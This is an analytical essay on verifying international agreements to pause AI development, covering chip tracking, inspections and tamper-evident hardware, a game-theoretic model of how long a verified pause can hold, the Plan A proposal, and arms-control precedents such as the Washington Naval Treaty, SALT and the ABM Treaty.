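In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared activities follow the rules and checking that none are undeclared. They consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. They note, citing Coe and Vaynman and a 2023 study by Baker himself, that verification has historically had to avoid leaking information that would endanger a state's security and, to a lesser extent, its trade secrets.

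A state could begin by declaring how much computing power it has and how it uses it. The declaration gives away little, but a dishonest state can leave things out. Inspectors could compare the chips' electricity use with what the declared work should need. If a site has 100,000 chips and the comparison is accurate to within 5 per cent, up to 5,000 chips could be doing other work undetected, which is enough to count as large-scale work by Baker and colleagues' definition.

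Tools for checking declarations are still at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, including cases where training was hidden inside work declared as serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, so inspectors don't have to monitor each chip.

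Counting chips is simpler than checking what they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, suggests using each chip's unique identifier to check that none is missing. A count doesn't show how the chips are being used, but it reveals their location to a potential attacker. It also misses any chips the state has not declared.

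New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that existing chips are the weak point. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the sites of only 15 per cent. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so intelligence agencies could probably find more. But satellites may miss sites that use less than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A state that split 100,000 chips among a dozen sites might therefore keep them all hidden.

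Visiting data centres is the most familiar method, because nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades. Inspectors can count chips, look for tampering and measure power use, but they can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. They can also learn about the cooling, power supply and guards, which would help with sabotage. In the earlier example of sabotaging a bid for superintelligence, a follower that puts the chance of war at 12 per cent won't attack if it has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, but it will if inspection reports raise that chance to 80 per cent. This helps to enforce the treaty if the leader is cheating, but it also makes it easier for a suspicious follower to attack a compliant leader by mistake.

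A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let sensitive sites use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. If the checks could not provide enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This would protect the owner's secrets, but the owner could no longer use the chips.

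Inspectors could learn more from training records about what the chips had done. If a developer kept a record of each training run, inspectors could repeat part of the run and check whether the results matched. This would be strong evidence about declared runs, but it would not reveal undeclared ones. Inspectors would also need code, data and saved copies of the partly trained model, which are much of what a rival would need to catch up.

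Baker and colleagues therefore propose running the check on a small group of computers that both sides have secured, so that neither can take away anything but the result. As with the missile-plant sensor, the inspecting state would not see the secrets behind that result. Among the problems they list as unsolved are building these computers and detecting code and data designed to fool the check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges a further risk, that published research on verification could serve as a guide for evaders.

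Even a perfect check of the records might not show whether a model is dangerous. The missile checks used physical measurements that experts on both sides could confirm. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance.

Tamper-evident hardware could eventually provide the most precise evidence. The chips would log their own work, and seals or sensors would show whether anyone had altered them. Some chips can already protect code and data even from the owner of the machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this feature needs more research before governments can rely on it, because the versions it reviews don't support jobs that use several chips at once. Training a leading model can take thousands of chips. Both sides may also distrust the hardware. A state whose chips come from a rival has reason to fear a backdoor,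 and the rival has reason to suspect the state of tampering with them.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also include "kill-switches" for shutting chips down. A state that controlled such a switch could turn off its rival's AI at the start of a war, so the switch would be a weapon as well as an enforcement tool. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but a government would still have to trust that nobody could bypass this requirement.

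Interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less new technology and could start sooner. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Both methods also carry some of the risk that Saddam saw in Iraq, because an inspector who can speak privately to a data centre's staff may be able to recruit one of them as a spy.

States could limit what inspectors learn by reorganizing their data centres before inspections begin. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that would train superintelligence away from those that run military AI, much as the superpowers separated missiles from space rockets. The owner would then be less able to move chips between training, customers and the armed forces, and it might have to give up that flexibility before knowing whether its rival would sign an agreement.

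## How long a verified pause in AI development can hold

Suppose the leader and the follower accept inspections and agree to stop improving their AI. Unless the agreement also limits chips, each keeps buying more. A state that cheats in the third year therefore has far more computing power than it had in the first, and needs less time to overtake a rival that is complying. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how fast that time shrinks and how long an agreement can last. The calculation centres on the response window, which is the time a state has to respond to a rival's breakout before the breakout becomes decisive.

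### How a follower catches up

Gan follows AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader covers this distance in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind and advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by copying or stealing its work. Gan calls this learning "diffusion" and assumes that it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

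A simplified version shows why a six-month lag can take 12 months to close. Capability is measured in months of recent progress, so the follower starts 6 units behind and both states gain 1 unit a month. Of the follower's 1 unit, 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, so diffusion closes about 13 per cent of the gap each month. If the leader halts and the follower carries on, the gap shrinks, leaving the follower less to copy each month and slowing its progress.

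| Months since the leader halted | Gap | Follower's gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

If a is the follower's own research per month, δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes and G the gap when the leader halts, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a).

In this example, the follower catches up in ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months. A follower that gained its 1 unit a month entirely from its own research would not slow down, and would catch up in six months.

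Gan takes the lag and the 12-month catch-up time as inputs from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then works backwards to estimate the share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion, which nobody has measured directly. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, that share is 81 per cent. With the simple formula and the same catch-up time, it would be 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

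### The price of deterring a breakout

In Gan's game, each state's payoff is 1 for surviving and another 4 for controlling what happens afterwards. If both states pause or both race, each expects half the control. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything is 10 per cent if neither state advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

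| Outcome for a state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both states race. To avoid that, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both states pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides in secret whether to keep to the pause. Gan measures monitoring by m, the rate per month at which it would expose a breakout in progress, and sets the cost to each state at 27 times m. A state that learns of a breakout in time can restart its own programme. Restarting gives it the race payoff of 1.0 instead of 0.6, so its threat to restart is credible.

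A breakout stays hidden for the whole response window, w, with probability e^(−mw). The cheating state then gets 3.2, and otherwise it gets 1.0. Complying is at least as good if

3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, so mw must be at least 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ and treats it as a measure of how tempting a breakout is. Deterrence therefore requires monitoring of at least 0.383/w, which means that halving the window doubles the monitoring the states need.

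There is also a limit on what they will pay. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race to each state, so neither will accept monitoring that costs more than 1.5. That caps m at 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement can satisfy both conditions only if 0.383/w is no more than 0.0556, or

w ≥ 6.89 months.

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has plenty of time to respond. Monitoring that produces 0.0319 findings a month is enough for the pause to hold, although at that rate it would take 31 months on average to expose a breakout. The monitoring places a burden of 0.86 on each state, more than half of what the agreement is worth to it.

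### Why the window shrinks

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. Research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. After a year of pause, the follower is just as far behind, but its own research would go twice as fast if it restarted. In the simplified model, that research would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 units a month, cutting the time needed to catch up from 12 months to 8.2. After two years of pause, it would rise to 0.8 units a month, cutting the catch-up time to 5.2 months. The full model, which also lets computing power grow during the breakout, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months.

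| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the states could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost so much that both would rather race.

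Anyone comparing the two states' AI models would have seen no change in those 19 months. In Powell's models of preventive war, a state loses bargaining power as its rival visibly gains strength. Here the gap between the AI models stays the same while the follower's ability to close it grows. A treaty that required the parties to detect cheating within a year would be adequate on the day they signed it. A year later, a follower that broke out could overtake the leader in 8.61 months. Inspectors who found the breakout after ten months would meet the treaty's standard, but the follower could already have overtaken the leader.

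If a pause lasted slightly less than 12 months, the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up, even if nobody noticed the breakout. Gan's example is a 36-month pause, which is long enough for a follower to catch up.

### What moves the date

The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how alike the two states are.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
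|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months. The limit at month 31.8 comes from the pause's end date, because by then less of the 36 months remains than a follower would need to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.79 months, which is longer than the states have even at the start.

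Safety research makes the agreement more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe is about a third lower if the follower has to do as much safety research as the leader. Gan applies this reduction to the 10 per cent risk in the game, which raises the payoff from mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less attractive, both states will pay more for monitoring, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the agreement would still last longer unless this raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

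A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either state would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

When the two states are equally capable, a breakout puts the cheating state ahead immediately, so Gan instead asks how long a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead equal to the first six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement can start. If it takes 12 months of progress, an agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it takes the full 18 months, until month 22.8.

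### Should the leader widen its lead?

If near-equals have the hardest time keeping an agreement, the leader might try to widen its lead before signing one. Gan finds that slowing the follower would lengthen the time it needs to catch up. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises that time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3. Both changes represent restrictions on chips. Halving diffusion, which represents better protection against copying and theft, raises it to 14.9. Small cuts to research or diffusion have about the same effect, since cutting either by a tenth adds roughly 0.6 months.

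A wider lead may also make the follower value the agreement less. In Gan's main example, each state gets half the control if they race, but a leader with a large head start would probably expect more. If it expects 55 per cent, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from a breakout, so the critical window rises to 8.94 months and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent, the critical window is 11.15 months and the agreement lasts until month 2.9.

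Gan reports the two effects separately because the model does not link a wider lead to a larger share of control. Combining them in Gan's equations shows that one can easily outweigh the other. Halving diffusion moves the last date from month 18.9 to about month 23. If it also raises the leader's expected share to 55 per cent, the last date is instead about month 16, and at 60 per cent it is between months 9 and 10. The leader would then have more time to respond to cheating, but its rival would have less reason to comply. This is a mild case of surplus capability because it excludes any fear that the leader will use its advantage to attack.

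The leader might instead slow its own development without waiting for an agreement. In the simplified version, it would still have to gain at least 0.2 units a month, the speed of the follower's own research, or the follower would eventually overtake it. The AI Futures Project proposes several ways to slow American AI, including a cap on monthly risk and a rule that, for AI research, companies may use only models trained at least nine months earlier. It prefers measures that slow progress late, when the systems are most dangerous and more useful for safety work.

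Gan finds that this timing can backfire if the follower keeps racing. Versions of these two rules reduce the risk from the leader's own AI, but the follower catches up just as AI becomes most dangerous. This raises the global risk of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 97 per cent under the cap and 87 per cent under the delay. Limiting research to 5 per cent of the leader's computing power throughout, and giving 25 per cent to safety, cuts the global risk to 41 per cent. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions about safety research, but they show that a rule chosen for one country alone may work badly when that country has a rival.

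### How much to trust the dates

The shrinking window is a much firmer result than month 18.9. As long as computing power keeps growing and the follower can do some research of its own, the catch-up time must eventually fall towards zero. Stretching the full-speed advance from 18 months to 36 moves the last date only to month 19.1. But the critical window comes from payoffs and a monitoring cost that Gan chose for illustration, and no evidence shows what survival or control is worth to a government. (Anthropic's Claude helped to derive the algebra and write the simulations. The critical window is easy to check by hand, but the simulated risks are not.)

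Gan's results depend heavily on the payoffs, as one test shows. In the main simulation, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, twice the risk in the game. If governments believed that figure, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart would not deter a breakout. After six months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible from the beginning, but the states have so little to gain from cooperating that the agreement fails almost at once. An agreement therefore has the best chance when both governments think a race is dangerous but not hopeless.

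The underlying risk figures are also rough. The AI Futures Project gives an 18-month advance and a 75 per cent chance of AI takeover "for the sake of example", and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard it is to make AI safe.

The main example fixes the leader's breakout time at 12 months, even though its computing power grows too. If that time shrinks in the same way as the follower's, and 12 months' progress at full speed is decisive, the follower is the first to run out of time to respond to the other's breakout, and the agreement ends at month 12.4. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, leaving out the harm to security from letting a rival look inside. If exposed secrets added 0.5 to each state's losses from inspections, the critical window would be 10.3 months and the agreement would end before month 6.

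In this model, monitoring can deter cheating even if most breakouts would succeed. Monitoring at the threshold catches 32 per cent of breakouts in time, and the other 68 per cent succeed. That is enough to make cheating no better than complying for a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but it gives a state little protection if its rival miscalculates or has a leader who likes to gamble. Even with the most monitoring both states could accept, a breakout at the start would still succeed 51 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, which the states would accept only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

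On the other hand, a breakout might achieve less than the game implies. Gan treats the follower as having won when it passes the frozen leader. In the simulation, however, a follower that breaks out on the first day and goes undetected for all 36 months still does not finish first. Once it is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts with three years' extra computing power and finishes first, at month 39.6. This follower would therefore have little reason to cheat unless a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack or for threatening the other side.

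In the model, findings are also public and always true. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan discussed below, doubts that real findings would be. Evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a verdict from a panel of experts who are known to disagree with each other. False alarms could end an agreement that both sides were keeping, and Gan concedes that including them would require a richer model. Even under ideal conditions, the game shows only that cooperation is possible, because both states still race if each expects the other to.

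### Plan A and its five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a much longer pause in Plan A, a scenario it recommends rather than forecasts. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability, pause in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

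Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the plan, explains how the two governments would gain control of the chips. They would order chip factories to supply only licensed customers, trace existing chips through sales records and the size of data centres, and move them to sites the other side could audit. The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

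Gan's equations support that estimate if the hidden project gets no new chips and learns nothing from outside. A project with 1.5 per cent of a state's computing power would have about 12 per cent of the state's research capacity, and would take more than 20 years to make the advance that takes 18 months at full speed. Under Plan A the project could learn from outside, because the plan requires AI companies to make their research public. But the larger danger is probably that a state would secretly use its audited chips, which are nearly all it has.

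By the time of the pause, Plan A would also have removed much of the lead that gives Gan's example its 12 months. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that China would nearly catch up in computing power and would have access to the same published algorithms. Gan's calculation for equally capable states is therefore the closer comparison. Plan A also has slower growth in computing power during the pause. Forethought quotes the planners' figures, which imply that the world's stock would grow by a factor of between about 1.3 and 2 a year from 2034 to 2040, compared with 4 in Gan's example. If a breakout would still take 12 months at the start of the pause, Gan's formula gives these dates:

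| Yearly growth in computing power | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| ×4 (Gan's example) | 12 |
| ×2 | 22 |
| ×1.6 | 32 |
| ×1.3 | 60 |

The agreement lasts to the end of a five-year pause only if growth is slowest. Even that may be too optimistic, because a breakout in 2035 would probably take much less than 12 months. Gan's example pauses AI when it can automate machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A pauses it near the top of Gan's scale, where the same computing power does research ten times as fast. Forethought also calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. It cites the planners' estimate that a tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. If that progress would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under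 Gan's square-root relationship, each tenfold increase makes progress only about three times as fast, but the window would still be very short.

If the window were half a month and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, deterrence would take 0.77 findings a month, nearly 14 times as many as the states would pay for. But monitoring under Plan A might cost far less than Gan assumes. Rodriguez and Cox, in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, estimate that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The states could probably afford such a system. But to stop 90 per cent of breakouts that take half a month, it would have to expose cheating within about a week on average, and Forethought fears that even a few days could be too slow.

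Plan A relies on a harsher response than a restart. Each side would put its data centres within the other's reach, with American ones in places such as Mongolia and Chinese ones in places such as Canada, so that either could destroy the other's chips if it detected a violation. In Gan's main example, if a side caught cheating got 0 instead of 1.0, the critical window would fall from 6.89 months to 4.4, and the agreement could last until about month 31. This assumes that the victim would carry out the threat, which Forethought doubts.

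Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's authors put the chance of anything like the plan happening at 3 to 15 per cent, and the chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. A failed pause could also leave the world worse off than before. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that it might use up the leader's head start and leave enough extra computing power for a faster and more dangerous race, though its author still thinks even a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

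A longer halt would give computing power more time to accumulate. Rodriguez and Cox note that Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if researchers could not make more advanced AI safe, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt until superintelligence can be developed safely. In Gan's model, an indefinite halt can last only if monitoring keeps getting cheaper, the agreement becomes more valuable, or computing power stops growing.

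Forethought leans towards limiting computing power first. Governments would ban new chip factories and data centres, and let AI improve slowly through better software. In Gan's terms, this would stop the clock during any later pause, because a follower's research would be no faster in the fifth year than in the first. The disadvantages are serious. Software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and models improved with more computing power may be easier to understand and control than models improved with new algorithms. Forethought isn't sure which route is safer, but it argues for starting with the one that is easier to reverse. If the software route turned out to be more dangerous, governments could still build more data centres. It would be much harder to persuade them to destroy data centres their economies depended on.

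## Agreement terms when capability is unequal and resolve is uncertain

Gan's dates rest on the assumption that a state that discovers a breakout in time will restart its own programme, and that its rival knows this. But a government might hesitate because experts disagree about the evidence, voters like the pause, or the leaders who signed the agreement don't want to admit that it has failed. A rival that expects hesitation has less to fear from inspectors.

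### When the rival doubts the response

Gan does not model this doubt, but a small extension can include it. (The extension and its arithmetic are not Gan's.) Let r be the probability, in the follower's judgement, that the leader would restart after a timely finding. Inspectors make m findings a month and the response window is w months, so a breakout meets a response with probability r(1 − e^(−mw)). An unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the follower, an answered one 1.0, and compliance 2.5. A response therefore costs the follower 2.2, and the risk of one has to take at least 0.7 off the value of cheating:

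r(1 − e^(−mw)) ≥ 0.7/2.2, or 0.318.

In the main example, the window is 12 months at the start and the states will pay for at most 0.0556 findings a month.

| Chance that the leader responds to a timely finding | Share of breakouts that inspectors must find in time | Findings a month needed at the start | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 0.032 | 18.9 |
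| 90% | 35% | 0.036 | about 15 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.042 | about 10 |
| 70% | 45% | 0.051 | about 4 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.084 | Never |
| 30% | More than 100% | No amount is enough | Never |

An agreement can start only if the follower thinks a response to a breakout is at least 65 per cent likely. At 50 per cent, monitoring would reduce each state's payoff by about 2.3, but the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race. If monitoring reduced payoffs by half as much, the agreement could start and last until about month 10. Below 31.8 per cent, even perfect inspections that did not reduce payoffs would not help, because the follower would expect a breakout to go unpunished even if everyone could see it.

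The follower's estimate of r depends partly on how much it thinks the leader cares about control. In Gan's example, control is worth 4 to the leader. Restarting recovers 1.2 of that, which is a 60 per cent chance of survival multiplied by half of 4. It also loses the leader 0.8, of which 0.6 is extra development costs and 0.2 is extra risk to its survival. If control were worth only 2 to the leader, restarting would recover 0.6, and the leader would stay paused. If control were worth 2 to both states, the follower would gain nothing from a breakout anyway. The threat to restart therefore fails when the follower cares much more about control than the leader does.

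The leader breaks even on responding when control is worth 2.67 to it. If the follower thinks the leader's value for control is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 4, it puts the chance of a response at 67 per cent, which is just enough for an agreement to start. If the range is 1 to 4, the chance falls to 44 per cent and no agreement is possible.

The leader might prove its resolve by paying for inspections, much as a defender can prove it would fight by buying more missiles than it needs. A leader that values control at less than 2.67 gains less than 1.3 from the agreement, so it would not pay 1.3 for monitoring. Paying 1.3 buys 0.048 findings a month, about 50% more than deterrence would need at the start if nobody doubted the response. Extra inspectors also frighten a neighbour less than extra missiles do.

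But the follower could misread the leader's spending on inspections. A leader may spend heavily because it greatly fears a race, and that fear makes it less likely to restart one. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, a leader that puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 60 per cent values an agreement at 2.1 more than a race. It would not restart the race after a breakout, because restarting makes sense only if it puts that risk below about 53 per cent. Spending on inspections is therefore good evidence that a state wants an agreement but much weaker evidence that it would enforce one.

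A treaty can also make the response automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint in 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. An AI agreement could end the pause after inspectors reported a breakout, unless both sides chose to continue it. This raises r, but it also makes false alarms more damaging. If inspectors had a 2 per cent chance each month of wrongly reporting a breakout, an agreement that both sides were keeping would have a 30 per cent chance of ending within 18 months.

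### What happens to the lead

Even if both sides were certain of a response, they would still have to decide what to do about the leader's extra capability. They could set the same limit for both, fix a ratio between them, freeze both at their current levels, or let each keep an unused reserve.

| Term | Effect on the leader's surplus | What the leader fears | What the follower fears |
|---|---|---|---|
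| Equal ceilings | Disappears as the leader cuts back or the follower catches up | Having less time to respond to a breakout | Advantages that the ceiling does not count |
| Ratio | The leader keeps a fixed share | A follower that grows until it is close enough to break out | Being permanently too weak to defend itself |
| Freeze | The leader keeps all of it | Growth in whatever the freeze leaves out | That the leader will use its advantage |
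| Reserves | Both keep unused capacity | A breakout that starts from the reserve | The same, from a larger reserve |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American total. Its planners reasoned that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack Japan would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. By that reasoning, the American fleet would have been too weak to attack at 10 to 7, with 1.43 times Japan's strength, but strong enough at 5 to 3, with 1.67 times.

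Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American tonnage in capital ships in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. If the American fleet lost more than a tenth of its strength by fighting so far from a major base, its advantage would fall below 1.5 to 1. The Americans therefore kept more ships but gave up some of their ability to use them against Japan. They also had little doubt about how much Japan would concede, because their codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegation.

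The Washington Naval Treaty's battleship limits lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it was leaving. Japanese officers had resented their country's lower ratio from the start, and many thought it marked Japan as a lesser power. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed by building more cruisers instead.

An AI agreement could copy this bargain by letting the leader keep more computing power while banning the uses of AI that most threaten the follower, such as tracking its missile submarines. Such a ban would be harder to verify. Anyone could see whether the Americans were building a naval base on Guam, but inspectors would have to examine some of the leader's most secret software to check what its AI was doing.

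A ratio also has to leave the leader enough time to respond. Gan keeps the follower six months behind and varies how fast it can do its own research compared with a leader at the same level of capability.

| Follower's research speed, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
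| 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | 4.4 | Never |

Since research speed grows with the square root of computing power, a follower with half the leader's computing power would work at 71 per cent of the leader's speed, and one with Japan's 60 per cent would work at 77 per cent. A ratio that a proud follower might accept could therefore be too generous for the agreement to work, at least at Gan's price for monitoring. Equal ceilings on computing power are worse for the leader, unless it has a lead that copying and faster research can't quickly erase.

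### A freeze that moved the race

In May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced the Interim Agreement, which for five years limited each side's long-range missile launchers to roughly the number it had built or was building. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The United States accepted the smaller number because it had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and roughly twice as many warheads.

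Much of the American lead in warheads came from putting several on each missile, which the United States had begun to do in 1970. It kept this advantage outside the agreement, which did not limit the number of warheads per missile. But the Soviet Union had larger missiles, and once it learned to do the same, it could fit as many as ten warheads on its heaviest ones. By the late 1970s, American planners feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles.

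The unequal numbers also met resistance in Congress, which asked that any later treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two governments agreed that each could have up to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. These equal ceilings became the basis of SALT II, signed in 1979. The United States never ratified the treaty, but both sides largely observed its limits until 1986. Equal ceilings were easier to defend in public than a freeze, although the two arsenals still differed in ways the ceilings did not cover.

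A freeze on AI models that left out chips or algorithms would have the same weakness. The follower might also refuse to accept second place permanently. Gan's calculations suggest that the leader could gain time by settling for less. If the leader expects 45 per cent of the control instead of half, the follower has more to lose from a breakout, and the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.7. Sharing the profits from AI, or access to the models, might have a similar effect. The leader would have to believe that it could bear the loss, and the follower would have to believe that the leader would keep sharing.

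### Limiting what takes longest to build

The other agreement of May 1972 was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. Suppose a first strike left the victim with 80 usable warheads. Those could destroy dozens of cities, but an attacker with several hundred interceptors might hope to stop most of them. Limiting both sides' defenses therefore made each side safer from a first strike.

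The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also restricted large radars, because these took years to build while a state could produce interceptors much faster. In 1983 American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow claimed that it was for tracking spacecraft. The United States complained for six years without leaving the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The case suggests that a slow response can be enough if the violator needs even longer to gain an advantage. An AI agreement might restrict chip factories for similar reasons, because a state needs years to build one and would find it hard to hide, but cheating with chips the state already has could take only months.

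The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, to build defences against states such as North Korea. The planned system was far too small to stop Russia's whole arsenal, but Russia could not be sure how much it would grow. Russia declared that it was no longer bound by the START II treaty, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

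A state could respond faster to a breakout if it kept reserves, such as chips, staff and saved models, ready for a restart. Even with monitoring at half the price, a two-month delay in restarting moves Gan's last date from month 31.8 to month 25.4. But reserves can also help a state cheat. If they shortened each state's response by two months but shortened a breakout by three, the response window would be one month shorter than without them.

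Seals could reduce this problem because a state needs secrecy to cheat but not to respond to a breakout. If the reserve chips are in a locked building with seals that immediately show when they've been broken, their owner can use the chips for a response but not for a secret breakout. The follower might still fear that the leader would invent a violation as an excuse to open a much larger reserve.

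### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to none of these terms. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI came up in trade talks between the two countries in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

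The next exchange was due by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government seems to have publicized any separate session of the dialogue between officials.

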